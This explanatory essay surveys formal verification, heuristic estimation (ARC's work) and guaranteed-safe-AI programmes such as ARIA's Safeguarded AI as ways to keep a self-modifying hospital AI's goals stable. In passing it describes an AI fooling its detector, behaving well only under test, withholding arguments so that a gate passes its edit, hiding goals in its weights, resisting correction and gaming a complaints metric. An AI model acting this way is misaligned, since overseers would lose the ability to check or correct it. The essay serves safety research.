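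Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI supervisor able to follow everything a general AI does must itself be a general AI, with the same need for supervision. A weaker checker that examines only finitely many of the AI's responses can always miss a version that behaves well on those and badly elsewhere. This is a real limit of testing, but a checker can also read code. For example, reading a program that consists only of the instruction "print 0" is enough to know what it does on infinitely many inputs. A checker can also be far simpler than the AI it supervises if the AI has to supply the proof, since checking a proof takes much less ability than finding one.

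### Programs that come with proofs

The usual reply to Rice's theorem is that it concerns all programs at once, whereas engineers choose which programs to build. Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but argue that developers can build models that are provably aligned and always halt. If every component has some property, and every permitted way of combining components preserves it, then anything built this way has it too, so nobody has to analyse an arbitrary program.

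Always halting isn't enough by itself. Consider a program that receives a number n, runs M for n steps, and drops a patient if M has stopped by then. It halts on every input, but whether it ever drops a patient still depends on whether M ever stops. Limiting the program to a finite set of inputs removes this obstacle in principle, because we could then try them all. In practice, an AI that reads a thousand words from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5000 possible inputs, which is too many to try, so the proof has to come from the way the system was built.

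A language in which every program halts must leave out some useful programs that also always halt. If we number the language's programs that take a number and return a number, we can define a new program that takes n, runs program n on input n, and adds 1. The new program always halts, but it isn't on the list, because it differs from each program n on input n. This loss of generality matters little in practice, since an AI could set a very generous time limit on each computation.

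Requiring proof has greater drawbacks. Gumbau Mezquita discusses *proof-carrying code*, in which whoever supplies a program attaches a proof of its safety and the recipient only checks it. Like a Gödel machine, the AI then has to forgo any change for which it can't find a proof. If it must also stop after each self-modification until the new version passes the check, nobody can use it in the meantime. A developer could instead allow only a small, fixed set of changes, but this would rule out some self-improvement. For the hospital AI, these drawbacks might be modest when it edits its database code. They would be much greater when it retrains a forecasting network, because nobody assembled that network from parts with known properties.

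### What network verifiers can prove

A trained network has some advantages over an arbitrary program. A single pass through it always finishes, and its weights are there to read. Verifiers for networks prove statements of the form "for every input in this region, the output stays within this range". A verifier might show, for instance, that a 1% error in a reported stock level never changes the hospital's order by more than 5%. (Similar bounds can limit the effect of a change to the weights.)

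In a common type of network, called a ReLU network, each artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the neuron is "on") or 0 otherwise (the neuron is "off"). Once we know which neurons are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 neurons have up to 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. A good verifier rules out huge numbers of patterns at once, though no known method does this quickly for every network.

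*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results on how hard it is to verify a network's properties. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponential time. For one idealised kind of transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, Bergsträßer and colleagues showed in 2026 that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially as well as the time. Großmann argues from these results that nobody can certify alignment in open-ended use, but grants that they describe the worst case. A particular network or a narrow enough property may be much easier to verify.

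Verifiers can save time by tracking ranges through the network instead of patterns. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each pass it on unchanged, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the ranges doesn't record that the two numbers are equal, only that both lie between 0 and 1, so it reports an output between −1 and 1. After many layers, the ranges may be too wide to prove anything useful. Tracking more of the relationships between neurons gives tighter ranges but makes the proof longer.

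### No agreed definition of a network's goal

Even with unlimited time, a verifier would need a statement to check, and there is no agreed way to write "this network's goal is to minimise shortages" as a statement about the network's weights. Everitt and colleagues could prove theorems about an agent's utility function because their agent has an explicit one, written separately from the rest of the agent.

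A network's goal is hard to define by its behaviour. If having goal G means always choosing the action that best serves G, no real network qualifies, because they all make mistakes. A looser definition would have to distinguish a clumsy attempt at G from a skilful attempt at something else. Behaviour may also be consistent with more than one goal. For example, "minimise shortages" and "minimise shortages among patients on the list" lead to the same orders whenever nobody is in transit between hospitals.

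Alternatively, we could look inside the network and say that it has goal G if some part of it represents G and the rest uses that part to choose actions. This sounds closer to what people mean by a goal, but it needs definitions of "represents" and "uses" that work for billions of weights nobody designed. The goal might also be spread over many parts that have other functions.

Researchers who want quantitative results therefore study properties that are easier to define than goals, such as how often a network gives the right answer on a task, or how often another program would classify the network's output as dangerous.

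### Short proofs about a small transformer

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, proves lower bounds on a network's accuracy. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained network's weights, what algorithm it has learned. The network was a one-layer transformer trained on Max-of-K, a task in which it must output the largest of K numbers. This task is easy to specify because every input has a clear right answer.

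The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input and count the correct answers, which gives its exact accuracy. If the input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, this takes 64^4, or about 17 million, runs. With twenty numbers it would take about 10^36 runs, which nobody could complete.

A shorter proof has to use some understanding of the network. Suppose its weights suggest that it attends most to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A proof could then check, for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of numbers, how strongly each number draws attention away from the other. It would then calculate the most that any remaining attention to the smaller numbers could distort the output. The proof has to count every input whose answer might change as a failure, even if the network gets it right, so the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy.

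Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that used different amounts of understanding of the network, and found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes shorter proofs possible. They also found that the accuracy that a proof guarantees can be used to grade the interpretation behind it. If researchers are wrong about what the network does, more of its behaviour is left unexplained and the guaranteed accuracy drops. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites follow-up work from 2024 and 2025, describes the method in general terms. A verifier program takes the weights and an explanation, and returns a worst-case limit on performance. It can grade causal explanations that researchers found by any other method.

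The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call *compounding structureless errors*. An interpretation captures the main pattern in the weights but leaves many small discrepancies that follow no pattern. A proof has to allow for them all pushing in the same harmful direction. If there are a million discrepancies of up to 0.001 each, the worst possible total is 1,000. If their signs are effectively random, the total will usually be around 1 or less. But a proof can't assume that the discrepancies are random, and since they have no pattern, there may be no short proof that they mostly cancel.

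This happened in a single-layer network on a very simple task. Gross and colleagues left larger models and harder tasks to later work, which they suggested might have to replace worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens.

### Arguments that new evidence can revise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has spent several years on arguments of this kind. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a habit of mathematicians, who treat two quantities as independent when they know of no connection between them. If A has probability a and B has probability b, they estimate that both occur with probability ab, and revise the estimate if they find a connection.

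Pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, are a good example. A number n near a million has about a 1 in 13.8 chance of being prime. If n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about once in 191 cases. But a large prime is odd, and if n is odd, n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 1 in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to 1 in 127. Applying the same correction for every prime gives a formula that predicts 8,248 such pairs below a million, and there are actually 8,169. This is not a proof, but anyone can examine the reason for each correction.

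Christiano and colleagues want a *heuristic estimator*, an algorithm that takes a quantity and a collection of heuristic arguments about it and returns a best guess. The main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the arguments that seem valid without also accepting spurious ones. This matters for safety because whoever decides which connections to point out could lower the estimated danger by leaving some out. A company eager to release a model would be tempted to do this, and so would an AI that wanted a gate to accept its edit. A correct proof, by contrast, stays valid whatever other arguments are added or left out.

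*The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents a theorem that, under general conditions, every impossibility result about perfect safety also holds when we permit a small error. This must depend on what the error measures. If the error is the share of inputs from a known source on which a program fails, we can estimate it by running the program on a random sample of those inputs, however complicated the code, provided the program always answers in reasonable time. But this takes far too many runs when failures are very rare.

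ARC's *Competing with sampling* is about estimating the probability that an AI model produces a catastrophic output on a random input. A program C inspects the model's outputs and marks the catastrophic ones. Suppose C marks an output only when three independent conditions hold, and each holds on one in a million inputs. Multiplying their probabilities gives 10^−18. Finding this by running the model on random inputs would take about 10^18 runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million.

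The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If the second and third always hold whenever the first does, perhaps because one hidden plan causes all three, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The example also assumes that the detector C is reliable. ARC points out that a model smarter than its detector could learn to fool it. The calculation would then give only the probability of a detected catastrophe.

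ARC's conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is roughly that, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, about as long as its list of weights, some estimator should always be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computing. The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this word, but informally, it means that the estimator should never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

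For example, suppose that a network takes n binary digits as input, and that nothing known about its structure suggests an average output other than 0. We try a hundred inputs and get the output 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^n, because nothing known about the network implies that the other inputs also give 1. Its estimate would rise to 1 only if it were given an explanation of why the output is always 1. That seems perverse for an ordinary network, but it is a reasonable precaution against an AI that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test.

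### Rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton, tested several methods for estimating how often a small transformer would produce a particular rare word or symbol when given random text of a certain kind, such as computer code or Spanish. Two of the methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that lead to the rare output and then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. Two others estimated the frequency by extrapolating from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs.

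The search methods did best. For one of the models, their average errors over eight kinds of text were 2.2 and 3.3. The extrapolation methods had errors of 3.8 and 5.8, and always guessing the same probability gave an error of 6.5. Extrapolation is closer to what ARC wants, because it doesn't need to find an example of the bad behaviour. Hilton said in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that extrapolation still beat naive sampling.

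*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found weaknesses in both approaches. The search often finds no input that produces the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero, which is the most dangerous mistake to make about a catastrophe. One form of extrapolation transforms the model's internal values so that they are uncorrelated, then treats them as independent. But uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. For example, a random number between −1 and 1 is uncorrelated with its own square but determines it. In language models, this error mostly made rare outputs look more common than they were, which is safer than the reverse but could lead a gate to reject many harmless changes.

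### Networks with random weights

ARC then turned to a simpler problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks of the kind that the ReLU verifiers handle. The task is to estimate the average output of a network with random weights over random inputs. The usual method is to run the network on N random inputs and average the outputs, which gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/N.

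Their method, *cumulant propagation*, starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the values in each layer in turn, without running the network. It describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones measure how pairs of values vary together, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The method keeps cumulants up to some order K, and a larger K usually means more accuracy and more computation.

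This method resembles the verifier that follows ranges through a network, but it keeps information that the ranges lose. If two neurons always hold the same number, their second-order cumulants show it, so the method correctly computes their difference as 0. It doesn't cover the worst case, and it treats whatever it leaves out as too small to matter.

Wu and colleagues prove that if the number of layers is fixed and the required accuracy is high enough, the best version of their method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks that use polynomials in place of ReLU. In experiments on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

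The most encouraging result came from estimating the probability of rare events. The researchers estimated how often a particular output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computing as 5,695 runs of the network. With that much computing, sampling is less accurate on average than guessing zero for probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, or about 1 in 570,000. It beat every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

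All these comparisons count arithmetic operations, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method is often slower than sampling on real hardware. The theorem also bounds the average error over random choices of weights, so any particular network could be an exception, and the theorem doesn't yet give a probabilistic guarantee about a trained network.

When ARC announced its White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to improve on these methods, it said that they break down as networks get deeper. The first phase used networks of 32 layers, each 256 neurons wide. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations on sampling. For the second phase, the organisers used wider, shallower networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, to give cumulant methods a better chance.

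One contestant, jamesrahenry, measured in *predicting a network without running* how deep a network must be before sampling beats formulas. At a width of 64, formulas were ahead up to about 24 layers, and at a width of 1,024 they were still ahead at 48. The first phase's networks were almost exactly on the boundary between the two methods. Another team calculated that, for networks of that shape, the standard formulas would have come about fifth even if every approximation in them had been replaced by the exact value.

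### From random networks to trained ones

The networks that matter for goal stability are trained rather than random. Training strengthens particular combinations of neurons, so a few of the astronomically many high-order cumulants may become important, and a method that drops them all will miss what the network has learned. ARC says good estimates are hard to get even for tiny trained networks. It hopes to give the estimator "advice" about which departures from randomness to track.

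ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction, with the random network at the start of training as the base case. The inductive step, which nobody has worked out, would be a procedure that updates the advice after each small change to the weights. If it worked, it would suit a self-modifying AI well, because every change would come with a new estimate of how often the AI would do something catastrophic, including things it had never done. A check could then reject any change that raised the estimate too far.

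ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains why the estimator has to follow training instead of examining the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a second goal could be hidden in a network's weights this way, even a perfect copy of the weights would be little help in finding it. Following training would reveal each piece of structure as it formed, but this would no longer work if an AI wrote its successor's weights directly and kept its method secret.

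In the same post, ARC says it has no non-trivial, fully understood example of finding structure and turning it into advice. It has also spent little time on what the AI should be aligned to, which it calls the most neglected part of the agenda. Even a perfect estimator would need a precise definition of catastrophe.

ARC's executive director, who rejoined it in 2026, described the agenda in *returning to arc* as two bets. One is that every surprising pattern in a computation has an explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The other, which the director thinks is less than 50% likely, is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI that is broadly better than humans makes its researchers obsolete. If the bet is a bad one, the director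 thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

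## What a proof assumes about values and the world

A formal proof establishes a formula, and people then have to connect that formula to something they care about. Mistakes in that step are invisible to a proof checker. Suppose every edit by the hospital AI comes with a machine-checked proof that no patient drops out of the shortage count. The AI could still lose track of patients for any of these reasons:

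- *Specification error*: the formula doesn't express what people want. It might define a patient as anyone with a bed number, which leaves out everyone in an ambulance.
- *Model error*: the formula is right, but the axioms misdescribe the software, the hardware or the surroundings. They might imply that records update instantly when updates really take an hour.
- *Proof error*: the derivation contains an invalid step, or the program that checked it has a bug.

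A machine check removes most of the risk of proof error, but it does nothing about a bad specification or a bad model.

### Encryption schemes with security proofs

Cryptographers have made all these mistakes, and MIRI used their experience as a warning. In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme with a proof of its security. The user multiplies two large primes and publishes the product, n. To send the user a number m, anyone can square m, divide by n and send the remainder. Decrypting the message means finding a square root of that remainder, which is easy for someone who knows the two primes. Rabin proved that anyone with an efficient way to decrypt messages without the primes could also factor n efficiently.

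Rabin assumed that factoring large numbers is hard, without proving it. Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system, soon pointed out a weakness in Rabin's scheme that had nothing to do with this assumption. An attacker can break the scheme much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice.

Suppose n is 77, which is far too small for real use. The attacker picks 9, squares it to get 81, and sends 4, the remainder after dividing by 77. The user's computer looks for a number whose square leaves that remainder, and returns one of the four possible answers, 2, 9, 68 or 75. If it returns 2, the attacker subtracts 2 from 9 and gets 7, which is a factor of 77. If it returns 75, the difference is 66, which shares the factor 11 with 77. The other two answers don't help the attacker, so each attempt has about an even chance of success. The attack relies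 on Rabin's own reasoning, which showed that any machine that decrypts messages, as the user's computer does, can also factor n.

Rabin's proof was correct, but his formal definition of security didn't cover attackers who could get messages decrypted. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher used another attack of this type to break an early version of RSA by studying the error messages that followed failed attempts.

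Other attacks exploit model error. Attackers have broken some systems by statistically analysing the electricity a computer uses and the radiation it gives off as it decrypts. Security proofs usually describe the calculation and leave out the machine that does it. The digital signature scheme with the faulty four-page proof is an example of proof error.

MIRI concluded that nobody can prove a system secure, safe or friendly in the strongest sense, because nobody can be certain that the specification is complete or that the proof has no mistakes. It held that proofs still give people more confidence than they could otherwise have, and that they work well alongside testing. It expected friendliness to be much harder to specify than security because it involves a lot of philosophy, which people are bad at.

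Cryptographers also publish their schemes, rivals attack those schemes for years, and users can switch to something better. But developers of advanced AI may not get to revise a badly specified goal if the AI is capable enough to resist correction.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

How much confidence should a proof give us if its premises might be false? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the answer for scientific reports on unlikely catastrophes, such as the claim that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. The formula is the one for a guarantee and its assumptions, where X is now the catastrophe and A means that the report's argument is sound:

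P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

A report can only estimate P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument is one in a thousand, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

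Now imagine a proof that the hospital AI's goal has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of changing over the next year. If there is a 1% chance that one of the premises is false, and a 10% chance that the goal changes in that case, the total risk is

0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. Reducing the chance of a false premise from 1% to 0.1% would cut this by a factor of ten.

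The 10% figure is often the hardest to justify, because we have to estimate how an AI would behave in circumstances we have failed to describe. If we have no basis for an estimate, the cautious choice is to assume 100%.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful people make mistakes. The raw retraction rate for biomedical papers was about 6 in 100,000, but according to one statistical model it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1–2% of drug administrations involved the wrong dose. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. A machine check would catch many such slips, but not a wrong choice of what to calculate.

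They therefore split the reliability of an argument into three factors: the chance that its theory is adequate, that its model is adequate given the theory, and that its calculations are correct. When astronomers estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is their account of gravity, and the model includes the asteroid's position, speed and mass. Everyone agrees on what counts as a hit, but a proof about an AI's goals needs a fourth factor, the chance that the specification describes the right thing.

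Suppose we are 95% confident in the specification, 98% confident in the axioms about the software and its surroundings, and 99% confident in a proof that people checked by hand. The probability that the whole argument is sound is then 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 92.2%. A perfect proof checker would raise this to 93.1%.

A second, independent argument can help much more. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. But two proofs of the same theorem from the same axioms share a specification and a model, so the second proof reduces only the risk of an error in the proof itself.

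If an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, any serious doubt about the argument raises the estimate, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. Some people object that doubt could just as well lower the estimated risk as raise it, which is true when the estimate is near 50%.

### Bugs in verified software

The mistakes that remain in formally verified programs tend to be outside the verified code. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the systems to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols.

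In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues used randomly generated programs to test compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, and reported more than 325 bugs. One compiler, CompCert, had a formal proof for most of its translation steps. In about six years of processor time, the researchers found no mistranslations in the verified part, although they did find mistakes in the parts without a proof.

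Proof works very well for what it covers. The bugs that remain are mostly at the boundary, where someone had to assume how the rest of the world behaves. Ord and colleagues mention a search routine in Java's standard library that had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years. The routine added two positions in a list, and if the list was long enough, the sum was too large for the computer to store. Someone could have proved the routine correct by treating the computer's integers as ordinary whole numbers, which have no maximum.

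For the hospital AI, the boundary includes ambulances, suppliers and nurses who type quickly. It is much larger than the boundary of a compiler.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call their combination of world model, specification and verifier *guaranteed safe AI*. This approach separates the assumptions so people can inspect them. They rank the ways of building each component by how much safety each way would provide if it worked.

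The weakest world models are black-box simulators trained on data. Stronger ones describe causes and effects in a form that experts can audit, and still stronger ones have been proved consistent with the laws of physics. The strongest approach needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. "The AI never orders more than 500 units at once" could be such a specification if the software works as described.

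Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a formal account of everything people might want in any situation. Hand-written rules for narrow properties fall in between, as do logical formulas that rely on a neural network to recognise concepts such as "person".

The verifier's scale has eleven levels:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
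| 1–3 | Tests, from improvised ones to standard sets and randomised variations |
| 4–5 | An automated search for failures, at level 5 using the system's internal states as well |
| 6–7 | A search that would eventually cover every input if it ran forever |
| 8 | A search with a known limit on how much it has left uncovered |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, or a proof that the probability is zero |
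| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. A search at level 6 improves with more computation, but it may not yet have reached the inputs that cause a disaster. They think level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because a proof checker can be a few hundred lines long, so people can read the checker even if the proof is far too long to read.

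A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low level on another. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for including doubts about the world model. If a proof covers n steps, and the model has at most probability ε of being wrong at each step, the AI meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in 10,000 per day, this lower bound is about 96.4% over a year but only 69% over ten years. Errors in the world model can accumulate even if a long proof is as reliable as a short one.

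Writing the specification is also difficult. To specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a developer would need a very detailed model of what happens when people follow its advice. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it *believes* is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm may stop doing so once an AI optimises it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. For example, if the hospital AI is designed to minimise complaints from the wards about drug shortages, it could make complaining harder instead of preventing shortages.

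The framework's guarantee applies to what the AI does, so nobody has to define or know the AI's goals, or understand its weights. A successor with a corrupted goal would be acceptable as long as the verifier passed all its actions. But the specification then has to rule out every harm that such a successor might attempt, because nobody is relying on its good intentions.

### Proof as the only path

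Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that proof is the only path that *guarantees* safe and controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. They wrote that if there is no proof that a system is safe, hostile AIs will very likely find and exploit its weaknesses. But however intelligent an AI becomes, it can't prove something false or do something provably impossible. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write a program and a proof of its safety, then check the proof on simple, reliable hardware.

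Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect these programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. An AI would learn how to do a task, and then it or another AI would turn that knowledge into ordinary code with a proof attached. Chips would run only code with a valid proof. Devices such as drones and DNA synthesisers would check each action against a formal rule, which they call a *provable contract*. A *meta-contract* would control changes to the other contracts, perhaps by requiring a vote, and the highest-level meta-contract might encode basic human values.

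A meta-contract is one way to handle an AI's proposal to change its own gate, but it works only if someone can write the relevant values as a formula. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to remain responsible for writing specifications, with help from AI. They suggested starting with easier ones, such as a requirement that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

Even that specification can go wrong. They mention that for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros. A valid proof that the missiles would launch only with the correct code would therefore have been almost useless.

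The phrase "provably impossible" also needs care, because a proof rules something out only within a mathematical description. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose verifying the hardware too, starting with the physics of simple components. This would extend the proof to more of the system, but the proof would still apply only to a mathematical description of it.

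Omohundro has also argued that if a system is safe, Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that a proof of its safety exists. But the theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that are true in every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms. A system could be safe in our world but not in all those structures, and then its safety couldn't be proved from the axioms.

When an intelligent attacker is looking for the one input that nobody tested, proof has a real advantage over testing. But it isn't the only path. A year later, Tegmark and Omohundro both helped write the guaranteed safe AI proposal, which also allows for bounds on probability and even estimates that converge on such bounds.

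### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson wrote one of the most detailed critiques of both proposals. His first objection is that proofs are about symbols, and that engineers have never proved how a complex machine will behave in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to check part of its landing system for design errors, but not to prove that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If so, perfect software would reduce a 50% chance of failure to about 40%.

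*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a *sound over-approximation*, which allows for everything that might really happen and probably for some things that can't. For example, a model might include only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature. The hospital AI's model might allow each delivery to take between one and six days. The proof then has to show that the stock will last however long each delivery takes within that range, so nobody has to predict when a particular van will arrive.

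Dickson also objects that a precise model needs precise data about its starting point. When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, they collected 1.4 petabytes of data. But a proof may need only a few facts about where a system starts. Omohundro gave the example of a weight on a spring. If there is no friction, its total energy,

E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

never changes, where m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from rest. Since ½mv² can't be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). With E = 2 and k = 4, the weight stays within a distance of 1 forever, and we don't need to know where it is now or which way it is moving.

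Critics doubted that complicated systems built from neural networks have such convenient properties. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI won't exploit it. Another comment dismissed useful sound over-approximations as infeasible.

The main difficulty is choosing a range of conditions that makes the proof useful. If the hospital's model allows for a strike that stops deliveries for a month, the AI has to keep a month's stock of every drug, including those that expire in a week. If the model allows for a supplier that never delivers, no ordering policy is provably safe. A narrower range makes a proof possible but may leave out what actually happens. Engineers have a long record that helps them choose the range for a bridge or an aircraft, but no such record exists for an AI that designs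 its successors.

Dickson's objection about specifications concerned DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro had imagined an AI that would produce only biochemical designs that were provably safe for humans. Dickson argued that we might have to simulate a new virus's effects on a whole body for years to predict whether it is harmful. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

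Omohundro replied that they had a much simpler task in mind. A biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and the machine would need a proof only that it couldn't make anything else. The theorem is manageable because people have already decided which sequences are safe. But a fixed list works less well for an AI whose job is to invent things nobody has considered.

One programmer in the discussion argued that it is realistic to prove that a program will keep doing its job however anyone attacks it, because the developer knows what its job is. It is much harder to prove that the program will never damage something else. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database on the other side of the world, and a proof would have to rule that out for every database. Similarly, developers may be able to prove that a hospital AI's edits won't crash its own software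 long before they can prove that its orders won't harm patients elsewhere.

Omohundro pointed out that engineers have already designed millions of reliable bridges by following well-tested rules, and that an AI could prove that its own design follows those rules. A critic answered that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand. A designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and look for a fault that the rules don't mention. Omohundro agreed that current engineering standards wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and argued that this was why we need stronger ones.

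This exchange shows why an AI's motives still matter when there is a proof. A specification with gaps may be good enough if the AI is trying to do what its developers meant, but dangerous if a successor is trying to do something else.

If a monitor detects that the world no longer matches the model, a backup system can take over. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which a capable controller may act only if a simpler, verified controller could still bring the system back to safety. The proof then has to cover only the next step or two. This would work for the hospital AI's orders, since a person or an older program could take over the ordering if stocks fell too low, but it would work for changes to the AI's goals only while the old version could still regain control and someone could tell that the goals had changed.

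Dalrymple and colleagues add that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate models of the world must be possible. That seems right, but it may not help defenders, because a guarantee has to cover every route an attack could take, while an attacker needs an accurate model of only one. The AI's model might also exist only in its weights, where nobody can audit it.

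A commenter asked Omohundro whether he could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. He answered that his focus was on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. He and his critics disagreed much less about that narrower aim, and most of them agreed that verified software would be valuable. Nobody had a theorem about the goals of a trained AI.

### What ARIA tried and changed

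The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's founder, David Dalrymple, was also lead author on the guaranteed safe AI proposal. In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), Dalrymple conceded that it may be impossible to verify a fully general AI. He proposed using such an AI to develop specifications for ambitious tasks, and then solutions that people could certify.

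ARIA first planned to build a *gatekeeper*, which would check an AI's outputs against a specification and a world model before they took effect. Teams would test it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

One team studied pharmaceutical supply chains, a real counterpart to the hospital AI's job. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, built mathematical models of their processes and identified the most promising uses. It then began working with industrial partners to build and test AI tools.

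In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand that would have trained specialised AI to use the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the leading models had improved faster than he had expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants. ARIA put the money into a general toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) describes the aim as a way to specify jobs for an AI and verify that it did them correctly.

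ARIA later dropped the second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It said that the pace of AI progress had disproved one of the programme's hypotheses, that dangerous AI might not become openly available. This hypothesis mattered because a gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can run a similar AI without one.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. There was good evidence that verified software could help. In an earlier American programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people aboard. The obstacle had been how much work proofs required as systems grew,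 but AI might now reduce that work.

By November 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team would attack each finished system. This is a sensible response to the cryptographers' experience, because attackers can find mistakes in the assumptions that a proof checker never examines.

ARIA reorganised its research areas in August 2026. According to a note on *Mathematics for Safe AI*, that area became part of a new one called Trust Everything, Everywhere, with its remit and active funding unchanged.

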